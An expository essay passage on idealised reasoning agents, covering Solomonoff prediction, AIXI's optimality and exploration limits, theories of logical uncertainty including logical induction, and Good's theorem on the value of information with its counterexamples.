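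$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-p_t)^2\;\le\;\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\cdot K,$$

where *p_t* is the probability the predictor gave to the correct digit at step *t*, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the sequence. Suppose that program is 1,000 bits long. The sum is then at most about 347. Each time the predictor gives the correct digit a probability below one half, it adds more than a quarter to the sum, so this can happen at most 1,386 times, however long the sequence runs. Hutter's example of such a sequence is the binary digits of π. The predictor makes its mistakes because it doesn't yet know which program is producing the digits. Once it is nearly sure, the quintillionth digit is no harder for it than the tenth.

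Without realisability, an agent can satisfy the loss bound and never settle on a hypothesis. Suppose Alexei watches a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads two thirds of the time and that it lands heads one third of the time, and gives them equal credence at the start. Every head doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis, and every tail halves them. When heads are ahead by ten, he favours it by 1,024 to 1. But in a long run of fair tosses the lead keeps switching between heads and tails, so he will repeatedly become almost certain of one hypothesis and then the other. His total loss never exceeds that of the better hypothesis by more than 1 bit, even though both are false. Demski and Garrabrant list such oscillation among the things that can go wrong, along with badly calibrated probabilities, arbitrarily bad estimates of averages and failure to identify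 causes.

### What is proved about action

No similar loss bound holds for agents that act. A predictor can recover from a wrong guess because guessing doesn't change what happens next, but an agent's first action can determine all its later rewards. Hutter shows this with two environments. In one, a first action of 0 leads to heaven, where every reward is 1, and a first action of 1 leads to hell, where every reward is 0. In the other, the outcomes are swapped. Whatever the agent does first, it ends up in hell in one of the two environments, and it learns which one it is in too late to use the knowledge.

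Even when mistakes are reversible, an agent can make far more of them than a predictor. If a machine has 1,048,576 buttons and only one ever gives a reward, 20 bits are enough to identify that button. A predictor that guesses the button's number and sees the right answer after each guess would soon stop making mistakes, but an agent that has to find the button by pressing may fail 1,048,575 times first. Hutter concludes that no useful bound on an agent's errors can depend only on how complex its environment is.

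Other agents may do better than AIXI in particular environments, but none has a higher expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by AIXI's own prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes this as the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal. Demski and Garrabrant consider the result fairly trivial, since it is essentially the definition of AIXI. Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that *every* policy is Pareto optimal when the environments include all the computable ones. For any policy and any rival, there is a computable environment that, once the two first act differently, rewards the policy forever and gives the rival nothing.

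If the true environment is computable, AIXI also learns to predict the rewards of the policy it is following, but it may never learn what other actions would have brought. Suppose Alexei knows that button A will pay 0.3 at every press if he never presses B. He has a credence of 0.2 that B pays 1 at every press, and a credence of 0.8 that pressing B once permanently stops both buttons from paying. The expected reward per press is 0.3 if he stays with A and 0.2 if he switches to B, so he stays with A. Both hypotheses predict the same results for A, so his credences never change. If B does pay 1, he will miss out on it for the rest of his life, even though he is logically omniscient and separate from the machine, and has the true rule among his hypotheses.

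AIXI's prior depends on the choice of universal computer *U*, because program lengths do. Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy, some choice of *U* makes AIXI follow that policy for as long as its expected reward stays above a small threshold. The resulting prior gives a lot of weight to an environment that permanently stops rewarding the agent if it deviates. For pure prediction of a computable sequence, changing *U* changes the number of errors only by a constant, but no such guarantee exists for action. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though it may still serve as a gold standard for AI.

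A more demanding test is asymptotic optimality, which requires an agent's expected future reward to approach the best that any policy could get from its current position. AIXI fails this test in some computable environments. *AIXIjs* (2017) explains that a Bayesian agent in effect eventually decides that its policy is good enough and that further exploration isn't worthwhile. Leike proved that an alternative called Thompson sampling passes a version of the test. A Thompson sampler picks one hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to its credences, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. A Thompson sampler with Alexei's credences would soon press B.

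If B is the button that stops all payments, though, pressing it is a disaster. The sampler still counts as asymptotically optimal, because no policy could earn anything afterward. Leike and Hutter give this as a reason to doubt that asymptotic optimality is the right standard.

The proof for Thompson sampling assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, need a similar assumption for AIQI, an agent that has no model of its environment. AIQI predicts the total reward that will follow each possible action, usually takes the action with the highest prediction, and occasionally acts at random. They prove that, with suitable settings, its expected reward eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible. The reward totals depend partly on what AIQI will do later, so its hypotheses have to include a correct account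 of both its own future behaviour and its environment.

### An ideal that nobody can run

Every hypothesis AIXI considers is a program that an ordinary computer could run, given enough time and memory, but no program can compute AIXI's own choices. Leike proved that AIXI is not even limit-computable, although Hutter had described it that way. An agent is limit-computable if a program could print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the agent's action, even if nobody watching could be sure that it had settled. Agents that come within any chosen margin of AIXI's expected reward can be limit-computable.

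An agent like Alexei, who always knows the best action in every computable game, has to be more powerful than the games he plays. Suppose a program could take the description of any computable environment and always choose the best action in it. Someone could then build a machine with two buttons that runs this program on the machine's own description, computes which button the program will press, and rewards only the other one. The program would always choose the wrong button on that machine, so no such program can exist. Alexei is therefore uncomputable, and no computable environment can contain him, which means that his logical omniscience about these games requires him to be separate from all of them.

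Leike notes that the same asymmetry keeps AIXI's hypotheses from including a world that contains another AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a Cartesian dualist in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Some later versions of AIXI change the set of hypotheses so that the agent can be part of its own world, including the version in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025).

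AIXI's defenders reply that an ideal doesn't have to be runnable. Hutter calls AIXI a theory or formal definition more than an algorithm. He assumes unlimited computing power and observes that this makes perfect chess trivial but not driving, because nobody has defined exactly what problem a driver has to solve. Leike ignores computing limits for similar reasons, and regards AIXI as an abstract description of a very capable AI, not as instructions for building one. The results on exploration support this defence, because an agent with unlimited computing power can still choose hell or stay with button A for ever. A faster computer would therefore not by itself solve these problems for a real agent.

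People have also built rough approximations of AIXI. Hutter's time-limited version, AIXI*tl*, considers only programs up to *l* bits long that run for up to *t* steps per cycle, and needs on the order of *t* × 2^*l* computing steps. For programs of 100 bits, 2^*l* is already more than 10³⁰. A cruder approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. Leike wrote in 2016 that neural networks easily outperformed such approximations.

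Demski and Garrabrant accept that an ideal need not be runnable, since studying it can help explain something that also matters for models people would run. They object to AIXI because the feature that makes it impossible to run also makes it too unlike the agents they want to understand. AIXI succeeds by updating on complete hypotheses, one of which is assumed to be true, and this requires an agent much bigger than its environment. An agent inside its environment faces different kinds of problems, which approximating AIXI would not solve.

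The digit game supports their answer. An agent limited to a certain number of computing steps has to decide which programs to run and how to assign probabilities to the outputs of those it hasn't run yet. AIXI's formula doesn't address either question, because AIXI already knows every program's output.

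## Probabilities for an agent that is not logically omniscient

The ordinary player in the digit game is as separate from her game as Alexei is from his, but unlike him, she isn't logically omniscient. She needs a credence that the quintillionth digit of π is even and a way to revise it as she works.

Suppose a colleague has given her the source code of a short program. Running it would take years, but four out of five of the colleague's earlier programs printed 0, so her credence that this one will too is 0.8. Her credence that the digit is even is 0.5. She then works through the code and proves that the program prints 0 if the digit is even and 1 if it is odd.

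"The digit is even" and "the program prints 0" were therefore equivalent all along. The probability axioms require equal credences in equivalent sentences, so her credences of 0.5 and 0.8 violated them even before she picked up the listing. The axioms also give her no way to learn from the proof, because they require her to be certain of the equivalence from the start, and conditionalising on a certainty changes nothing.

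Informally, it is easy to see what she might do. Before the proof, she treats the digit and the program as unrelated, which gives these credences:

| | Program prints 0 | Program prints 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Digit is even | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Digit is odd | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The proof rules out "even and prints 1" and "odd and prints 0". Rescaling the remaining 0.4 and 0.1 gives 0.8 and 0.2, so her credence in "even" rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The expected value of pressing the button rises from zero to £6, though she has observed nothing new. But the two cells she crossed out describe arithmetical impossibilities, which ordinary probability theory would have given probability zero from the start. A theory of logical uncertainty has to allow them a positive probability until she rules them out.

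### Hacking's weaker axioms

Hacking allowed them in 1967 by counting a world as possible until the person has ruled it out. His axioms give a probability of 1 only to what the person knows to be true, and they add the probabilities of two incompatible sentences only if the person knows that the sentences are incompatible. The player may therefore keep her credences of 0.5 and 0.8 until she finishes the proof, and then they must be equal.

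This requires a narrower notion of knowledge than the one in epistemic logic. On Hacking's account, someone can know *p*, know that *p* implies *q*, and be able to infer *q*, but still not know *q* until she makes the inference.

The philosopher Daniel Garber had similar aims but thought the drawbacks of this approach were too great. He argues in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) that tying coherence to a person's knowledge loses much of the mathematics of probability and puts a philosophically troublesome notion into the foundations of probability. For example, the theorem that a consequence is at least as probable as what it follows from would hold only for consequences the person has noticed.

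A larger gap, for anyone who wants to build an agent, is that Hacking's rules don't determine what to believe before a proof is found. They let the player split her credence evenly between "even" and "odd", or be 99% sure of "even" for no reason.

### Garber and the orbit of Mercury

Garber was trying to solve a puzzle about scientific evidence. In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravity on the ground that it explained an anomaly in the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that this should have been useless to a Bayesian. If the evidence *e* already has a credence of 1, it also has a credence of 1 given the theory *h*, and so

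$$P(h\mid e)=\frac{P(h)\,P(e\mid h)}{P(e)}=P(h).$$

Garber replied that Einstein discovered in 1915 that *h* implies *e*, rather than *e* itself. A logically omniscient physicist could never make such a discovery. She would see all of a theory's consequences as soon as she thought of it, so her first credence in it would already reflect its success with Mercury. Garber accepted that old evidence adds nothing when somebody designs a theory to yield *e* and knows from the start that it does.

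I. J. Good suggested that credences change as people find proofs. When the physicist learns that *h* implies *e*, she sets her credence in *e* given *h* to 1 and then adjusts her other credences to fit. Garber objects that there are too many ways to make these adjustments. If she started with 0.4 in *h* and 0.3 in "*h* and *e*", she could lower the first to 0.3, raise the second to 0.4, or move both to 0.6. Good's rule also wouldn't change Einstein's credences, because his credence in the anomaly given his theory was already 1.

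Garber proposes giving "*h* implies *e*" a credence like any other sentence and conditionalising on it. This requires a credence below 1 in something that may be a logical truth. To allow that, he stops treating the Bayesian agent as a scientific robot that reasons in one complete language, and compares the theory instead to a hand-held calculator used for one problem at a time. The user enters only the sentences at issue, and the calculator treats each as an *atom*, a unit with no internal structure. Every way of marking the atoms true or false counts as a possible world. Since "*h* implies *e*" is also an atom, it is false in some of these worlds, whatever it means outside the calculator. A bet against it can therefore win, so a credence below 1 in it is no longer incoherent.

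To make the atom behave at least somewhat like an implication, Garber adds a condition:

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and “}A\text{ implies }B\text{”}) = P(A \text{ and “}A\text{ implies }B\text{”}).$$

The agent then gives no credence to a world in which *A* is true, *A* implies *B*, and *B* is false. Garber's numerical example, in which *e* is certain, shows that an agent who meets this condition can still be uncertain about implications.

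| | *h* implies *e* | *h* does not imply *e* |
|---|---|---|
| *h* is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| *h* is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The physicist starts with a credence of 0.4 in the theory. When she finds that it implies the old evidence, she keeps only the possibilities in the left column, and her credence rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Garber proved that such examples exist for any starting credences strictly between 0 and 1 in *h* and in the implication, provided that *e* is not a contradiction and that the truth-functional structure of *h* and *e* doesn't already make *h* rule out *e* or make *e* guarantee *h*.

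The proof shows only that the rise is allowed, not that it is reasonable. If the top row were 0.1 and 0.3 and both entries in the bottom row were 0.3, the physicist would again start at 0.4, but the discovery would lower her credence to 0.25. The discovery raises her credence in the theory only if she thinks the implication is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. Garber could find no illuminating general account of when people should think so, and he left it to historical work to show whether Einstein had credences that met this condition. Glymour similarly complained that the interesting question is what kind of connection between theory and evidence counts as support, and that degrees of belief don't answer it.

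Garber's agent must also be certain of every sentence that is true in all the calculator's worlds, and with forty atoms there are more than a trillion worlds to check. Yet she may know too little about implication, since she can be certain that *A* implies *B* and that *B* implies *C* and still doubt that *A* implies *C*. Garber's condition would hold even if "*A* implies *B*" were a label for "*A* and *B*". He could add conditions to rule these cases out, but he recognises that each one brings the agent closer to the omniscience he was trying to remove.

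### Gaifman's restricted sets

The logician Haim Gaifman proposed a related approach in a 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources. He restricts credences to a limited set of sentences and requires them to be coherent only with respect to relations that can be found by reasoning within that set. Unlike Garber's atoms, the sentences keep their ordinary arithmetical structure. If the set contains the player's two sentences but not the steps that connect them, she can hold credences of 0.5 and 0.8 without violating this requirement, but they must agree once she adds those steps to the set.

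The restriction is realistic, since nobody has opinions about every sentence of arithmetic at once. It also makes credences depend on which sentences a person is considering. Take a particular 100-digit number that ends in 7. About one in 230 numbers of that size is prime, so someone who considers only its size might give "this number is prime" a credence of 1/230. If she then considers the last digit, she can exclude the even numbers and the multiples of 5, and her credence rises to 1/92. She could see the 7 from the start, but coherence within the first set of sentences did not require her to consider it.

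Like Hacking's axioms, a restricted set allows an even split for the quintillionth digit but doesn't require it. An agent that must act before it has a proof needs a standard for judging which unproved guesses are better.

### Credences as market prices

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues supply such a standard in *Logical Induction* (2016). They imagine a market with a share for every sentence of a formal language. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a credence of 0.5. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every sentence and has to buy and sell shares at that price.

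The reasoner learns theorems gradually from a *deductive process*, a program that releases a growing list of them. In the standard example, the list on day *n* contains every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters in Peano arithmetic, the usual set of axioms for whole numbers. The reasoner aims to reach sensible prices well before theorems appear on the list.

A *trader* is a program that reads the day's number and the history of prices and places orders. It is *efficiently computable* if it produces its strategy for day *n* within a number of steps given by some fixed polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked about $5 by then. From then on, every share is worth $1, and the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

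The general definition of exploitation considers every value that a trader's holdings could have, on every day, in every world that still looks possible. Let *Tᵢ* be the trade on day *i*, including the cash paid or received, and let *W* be a way of marking all sentences true or false. The trader exploits the market if the set

$$\left\{\,W\!\left(T_1+\cdots+T_n\right)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ W\text{ fits the theorems released by day }n\,\right\}$$

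has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader risks a finite amount and can gain an unlimited one. A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

"Fits" means only that *W* makes the released theorems true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. Many such worlds are mathematically impossible in ways that nobody has yet proved, so they play the same role as the worlds that Hacking's reasoner hasn't ruled out. Under this definition, traders can still profit from noticing simple logical relations. Suppose that "*A* or *B*" is provable but neither *A* nor *B* is. A trader who buys ten shares of *A* at 20 cents and ten of *B* at 30 cents spends $5. Once "*A* or *B*" is released, the holdings are worth at least $10 in every remaining world, although the market may never settle which is true.

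The criterion is a weaker form of the Dutch book requirement. It allows a logical inductor to lose money to a bookmaker who happens to know the quintillionth digit, but it rules out any efficient strategy that could win unlimited amounts from the inductor while risking only a limited amount.

### How to compute the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for every deductive process, some computable market meets this standard, even though it has to withstand infinitely many traders. Their algorithm builds the market as follows.

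1. List all the efficiently computable traders, and bring more of them into play each day.
2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and cut back any trade that could push a copy's losses past its budget.
3. Combine the copies into one large trader, with weights that halve at each step down the list and at each increase in budget. With these weights, the copies' losses can never total more than $2.
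4. On day *n*, search for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. Over all days together it then gains at most $1.

If one of the original traders could exploit these prices, a copy with a large enough budget would make unlimited profits. The other copies could lose at most $2 in total, so the large trader would also make unlimited profits, which the fourth step prevents.

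The search in the fourth step succeeds only because traders have to respond smoothly to prices. A sentence can be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that buys this sentence whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells it otherwise places an order at every price. A smooth trader has to buy less and less as the price approaches the point where it starts to sell, so at some price it does neither.

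Like the Solomonoff prior, the large trader is a weighted mixture, but it mixes betting strategies instead of complete hypotheses about the world. A strategy can therefore contribute without anyone knowing everything that a hypothesis implies.

### What a logical inductor learns

The price of each sentence converges. If it kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, making at least 20 cents each time and never risking more than 40. Similar arguments show that the limiting prices obey the probability axioms. The price of every theorem converges to 1 and that of every refutable sentence to 0, and if *A* provably implies *B*, the limiting price of *B* is at least that of *A*.

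This alone is a modest achievement, because a reasoner could eventually get every theorem right by pricing everything at 0 and changing a price to 1 when a proof arrived. The more striking results concern prices before the proofs arrive. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer to run, and no general proof of the pattern exists. The sentence "on input *n* the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, but checking it may take until long after day *n*. A logical inductor's price for the *n*th sentence on day *n* nevertheless tends to 1. If it kept dropping below, say, 95 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and make at least 5 cents.

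Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the collaboration between the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often produced formulas without proofs, and G. H. Hardy, who checked them. After enough of the formulas turned out to be correct, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before proving it.

A logical inductor learns frequencies where there is no pattern to find. One example is the sequence "the 10th digit of π is even", "the 100th digit is even", "the 1,000th digit is even" and so on. The positions grow so quickly that a trader limited to polynomial time presumably can't calculate the *n*th of these digits by day *n*. If half of the sentences are true, and no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subsequence with a different proportion, then the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* tends to 50 cents. Hacking's and Gaifman's accounts permit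 this even split but don't require it. Garrabrant and colleagues use positions that grow even faster, and show in the same way that the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents.

However, good prices can look bad for long stretches. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list that contains one sentence about an unpredictable digit once, another 10 times, a third 100 times, and so on. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should price each sentence at 50 cents. If the sentence that appears a billion times is true, the reasoner will have priced a billion true entries in a row at 50 cents. For such lists, they can prove that the average price comes arbitrarily close to the proportion of true sentences again and again, but not that it stays close.

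Logical inductors can also handle empirical questions. Their final prices for sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute stay strictly between 0 and 1, so an agent can use such sentences to describe its observations and condition on them. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) state in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that, with enough time to think, a logical inductor performs universal empirical induction, the task Solomonoff's predictor was designed for. A logical inductor also comes to hold accurate beliefs about its current prices and to trust its later prices more than its current ones. Both properties matter once an agent has credences about its own choices.

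### The weakness of long-run guarantees

The quintillionth digit of π is the eighteenth item in the list of digits at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The theorem about frequencies describes the limit of the prices as the list goes on. It does not restrict the eighteenth price or bound how long the market takes to get close to 50 cents.

Replacing a logical inductor's prices for the first trillion days with nonsense still leaves a logical inductor, because a trader can make a lot of money from those prices but not an unlimited amount. The player therefore can't use the criterion to show that 0.5 is a better credence than 0.99 for one particular digit on one particular day. Solomonoff's predictor has a much stricter limit on its total errors, but it is logically omniscient.

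The algorithm also uses enormous amounts of computation, and it doesn't choose which questions to think about, though a player with a single button to press would have to. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Its main achievement is to show that a computable reasoner can have well-defined credences about mathematics that improve faster than it can find proofs, and that a single condition on betting implies many of the properties people had asked for separately.

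### What no program can compute

Some of those properties are incompatible. *Logical Induction* lists among them a requirement, which goes back to Gaifman, that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a true generalisation should approach certainty that it holds for every number. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) explicitly constructs probabilities that meet a demanding list of requirements, including Gaifman's. But Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that no program can even approximate such a belief state.

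In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) explain where this kind of difficulty comes from, starting with two demands that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made of any formal theory of inductive reasoning. The theory's language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, which requires at least arithmetic, and its probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable.

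Gaifman and Marc Snir's 1982 framework gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues prove that no such probability function is definable in arithmetic, meaning that no formula about whole numbers can specify its values. If one could, the formula "sentence x has probability 1" would pick out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no arithmetical formula can do that, because anyone with such a formula could construct a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. Every computable function is definable in arithmetic, so no program can compute these probabilities.

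Requiring probability 1 only for what Peano arithmetic can prove doesn't help if Gaifman's condition on generalisations is kept. Take the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, each instance can be proved by calculation, so any finite conjunction of instances has probability 1, and Gaifman's condition gives the generalisation probability 1. If it is false, a calculation refutes some instance, and the generalisation has probability 0. The same reasoning extends step by step to more complex sentences, so every arithmetical sentence has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

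Mercier and colleagues therefore drop Gaifman's condition and keep only the requirements that every theorem of Peano arithmetic gets probability 1 and that, when two sentences are provably incompatible, the probability of their disjunction is the sum of their probabilities. Such probabilities can be defined in arithmetic. One way is to go through all sentences in order and accept each one, or its negation if the axioms and the sentences already accepted refute it. Giving 1 to the accepted sentences and 0 to the rest satisfies both requirements, and a weighted average of several such functions gives intermediate probabilities. No program can decide in general whether a refutation exists, but a program can answer that there is none and revise that answer if it finds one. The probabilities are therefore limit-computable, like the agents that come within a chosen margin of AIXI.

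Mercier and colleagues also prove that no method can do better. If a program could calculate such probabilities to any desired accuracy, someone could go through the sentences of arithmetic and, at each one, choose the sentence or its negation so that all the choices so far had a positive joint probability. At least one option always qualifies, and the program would eventually detect it. This would produce a computable list that settles every arithmetical question without contradicting the axioms, which Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out. No program can produce estimates that only rise towards the right values either. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to 1, so rising estimates for each would allow both to be calculated to any desired accuracy.

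Logical induction is consistent with this rule because its computable prices and its coherent prices are different functions. The prices on any given day are computable, so by the theorem of Mercier and colleagues they must be incoherent. The limits of these prices are coherent probabilities over arithmetic, but they are only limit-computable. A program can print a sentence's price for each day, and these prices converge, but no program can always work out how long to wait for a given accuracy.

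The final prices avoid Tarski's theorem because they don't give 1 to every arithmetical truth. For example, it is true that no proof in Peano arithmetic ends in a contradiction, but Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic can't prove this, so the sentence's final price is below $1. For any particular proof, a calculation can confirm that it doesn't end in a contradiction, and the price of that claim ends at $1. A logical inductor thus becomes certain of every instance of the generalisation but never of the generalisation itself, which violates Gaifman's condition.

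Mercier and colleagues regard limit-computable probabilities as useless to finite beings. They point out that statisticians also rely on long-run results but can usually say how quickly their estimates improve, whereas no comparable rate is available here. They suggest looking for a computable function that is not logically omniscient but learns logic over time, perhaps by requiring only that someone who has learned *A* and "*A* implies *B*" can conclude *B*. The daily prices of a logical inductor already offer computable credences that learn logic, though each day's prices are incoherent. The player could look up today's price for "the quintillionth digit is even" and act on it, but no theorem would establish how good that price was.

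## The value of information

Suppose Alexei gets only one press on the two-button machine. Before he presses, somebody offers to tell him for free which of the four possible rules the machine follows.

| Rule | Credence | Press A | Press B | Best button for that rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither button pays | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A pays | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only B pays | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
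| Both pay | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | | **0.4** | **0.3** | **0.6** |

If Alexei presses straight away, he has to pick one button for all four rows. The better one is A, with an expected payoff of 0.4. If he hears the rule first, he can pick the best button in each row, and his expected payoff rises to 0.6. The difference of 0.2 is the value of the information.

Hearing only whether A pays would be worth just as much, because he could press A if it pays and B if it doesn't. Hearing only whether the two buttons pay the same amount would be worth nothing. If they do, it makes no difference which he presses, and if they don't, A is still the better bet.

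### Good's theorem

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility. "Free" here rules out costs of every kind, including time and missed opportunities. Let *P(e)* be the agent's credence that it will observe *e* if it looks, and let *V(a | e)* be the expected utility of act *a* once it has observed *e*. The theorem is

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a V(a\mid e)\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_e P(e)\,V(a\mid e).$$

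In words, the average of the maxima is at least the maximum of the averages. The left side is the value of looking first, when the agent can choose the best act for each observation. The right side is the value of choosing now, when the agent must use the same act whatever the observation would have been.

To prove it, let *a\** be the act that is best without looking. After any observation *e*, the best act is at least as good as *a\**, because *a\** is still available. This holds for every *e*, so it also holds on average. Looking is strictly better if the agent gives positive credence to some observation after which *a\** would no longer be best.

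Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the agent to a government that can either impose one tax regime on the whole United States or choose the best regime for each state. If the government cares only about total income, choosing state by state can't do worse, since it could always choose the same regime everywhere.

Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Savage proved a version of it in 1954.

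The theorem is about expected utility, so true information can still lead to a worse outcome. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, describes someone who gives equal credence to sun, wind and rain. Staying in is worth 8 whatever the weather, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, or 7 on average, so she plans to stay in. If she learns that it isn't raining, going out is worth 10 on average, and she goes. If it turns out to be windy, she gets 6 instead of 8. But learning whether it is raining raises her expected utility from 8 to 9⅓.

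The proof relies on three premises:

1. Looking doesn't change what the acts are worth. It doesn't alter their outcomes, and it isn't itself a sign of which state is actual.
2. The possible observations form a *partition*, which means that exactly one of them is true in each possible world. The agent learns which one.
3. The agent is sure that it will conditionalise on what it observes and then choose an act with the highest expected utility.

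In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms illustrates a breach of the first premise with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When they need it, Abbott asks whether he is sure it's dry, and Costello says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to check.

Alexei satisfies all three premises as long as looking doesn't use up moves or change the game. The game responds only to his button presses, he always knows exactly what is on his screen, and he never makes a mistake in reasoning. Other agents can have good reasons to refuse free information.

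### When knowing spoils the outcome

A reader is choosing between a crime novel and a biography when somebody offers her a plot summary that names the novel's villain. Suppose the novel is worth 10 to her if she doesn't know the villain and 2 if she does, and the biography is worth 6. If she refuses the summary, she reads the novel and gets 10, but if she accepts it, she reads the biography and gets 6. Schwarz calls this case Crime Novel in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. Evidential and causal decision theorists would both refuse the summary.

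Crime Novel is a counterexample because the reader's own ignorance is part of the outcome she values, not because anyone has predicted what she will do. Her enjoyment doesn't depend on who the villain is, so a calculation based only on the possible plots gives the novel a value of 10 after every summary.

The usual reply is to redescribe the problem. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, argue that such information isn't free, because having it directly changes the utility of the outcomes. A commenter on Schwarz's post suggests treating "read the novel in suspense" and "read the novel knowing the villain" as different acts. On that description, the summary makes the best act unavailable, so the theorem no longer applies.

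This seems a fair defence of the theorem, but it makes it less useful as advice, because the reader can't conclude that she should look until she has checked that knowing the answer won't matter to her in itself. The redescription also lets a separate agent face the same choice. If Alexei's utility depends on everything he has seen on the screen, in order, he can rank "summary, then novel" below "novel" without having any beliefs about his own mind.

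Schwarz thinks the case also reveals a problem with the partition. Conditional only on the butler having done it, the reader is still confident that the novel would thrill her, since she might not know about the butler. After reading the summary she isn't confident at all, because she has learned both that the butler did it and that she now believes this. If her evidence has to include everything she learns, each possible piece of evidence will contain the fact that she believes some account of the plot. These pieces don't cover the worlds in which she never reads the summary, so they aren't a partition. Schwarz concludes that the same is true of every realistic observation, though the extra fact about the agent's beliefs usually doesn't affect what the acts are worth.

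### When somebody has predicted the agent

In a version of Newcomb's problem that Schwarz calls Newcomb Revelation, the player may look inside the blue box before she chooses, and the demon took this offer into account when it made its prediction. If the demon is again 95% reliable, an evidential decision theorist who doesn't look will take only the blue box, with an expected value of £950,000. If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, because her choice is no longer evidence about the contents. Looking is therefore a sign that the demon predicted two-boxing and left the blue box empty. The expected value of looking is only £51,000, the same as taking both boxes without looking, so she declines to look.

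Good's formula gives a different value for looking. If the player is confident that she will refuse the offer and take one box, her credence that the million is there is 0.95. Averaging over what she would see gives 0.95 × £1,001,000 + 0.05 × £1,000 = £951,000. This calculation ignores the fact that choosing to look would be evidence that the million is not there.

A causal decision theorist has no reason to refuse. She is going to take both boxes anyway, and looking can't empty the blue one. Skyrms discusses the same failure of evidential decision theory and offers a version of the proof for causal decision theory. He takes each state *K* to fix the chance of every consequence *C* of every act *A*, and defines the expected utility of an act as

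$$U(A)=\sum_K P(K)\sum_C P(C\mid A, K)\;U(C, A, K).$$

Skyrms then adds two conditions. The first is that, given the act, the state and the consequence, the result of the observation makes no difference to utility, which makes precise the idea that the information is free. The second is that, given the act and the state, the result makes no difference to the chance of any consequence, so the observation only helps the agent work out which state is actual. He argues that Good's theorem holds whenever both conditions do.

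Schwarz finds the argument "hand-wavy" and offers a case, Rain, that suggests it is fallacious. An agent will choose between a black box and a white box, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. The weather has nothing to do with the money. But a reliable predictor has already filled the boxes according to whether she expected the agent to look:

| | Predicted to look | Predicted not to look |
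|---|---|---|
| Black box | $1 | $0 |
| White box | $0 | $2 |

The agent starts with a credence of 0.5 in each prediction. If she doesn't look, she takes the white box, which has an expected value of $1, against $0.50 for the black one. If she looks, she will become confident that the predictor expected her to look, and she will take the black box. Looking doesn't affect what is in the boxes, so a causal decision theorist uses her present credences to value this plan at $0.50, and should not look. An evidential decision theorist would also choose not to look, because not looking is a sign that the white box contains $2.

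Rain appears to meet both of Skyrms's conditions, but the proof also requires that the credences the agent might have after looking average out to her current ones, and in Rain they don't. If she learned only about the weather, her credence that she was predicted to look would stay at 0.5. But she also learns that she looked, which raises that credence to nearly 1 whatever the weather.

Pettigrew reports a 2024 theorem by Michael Nielsen that gives Skyrms's repair some support. The theorem covers theories that value an act by supposing that the agent performs it. According to the theorem, only one family of these, a kind of causal decision theory, never gives free information a negative value. But Nielsen's comparison starts from the same credences whether or not the agent looks, so the theorem doesn't cover cases like Rain, in which looking is itself evidence.

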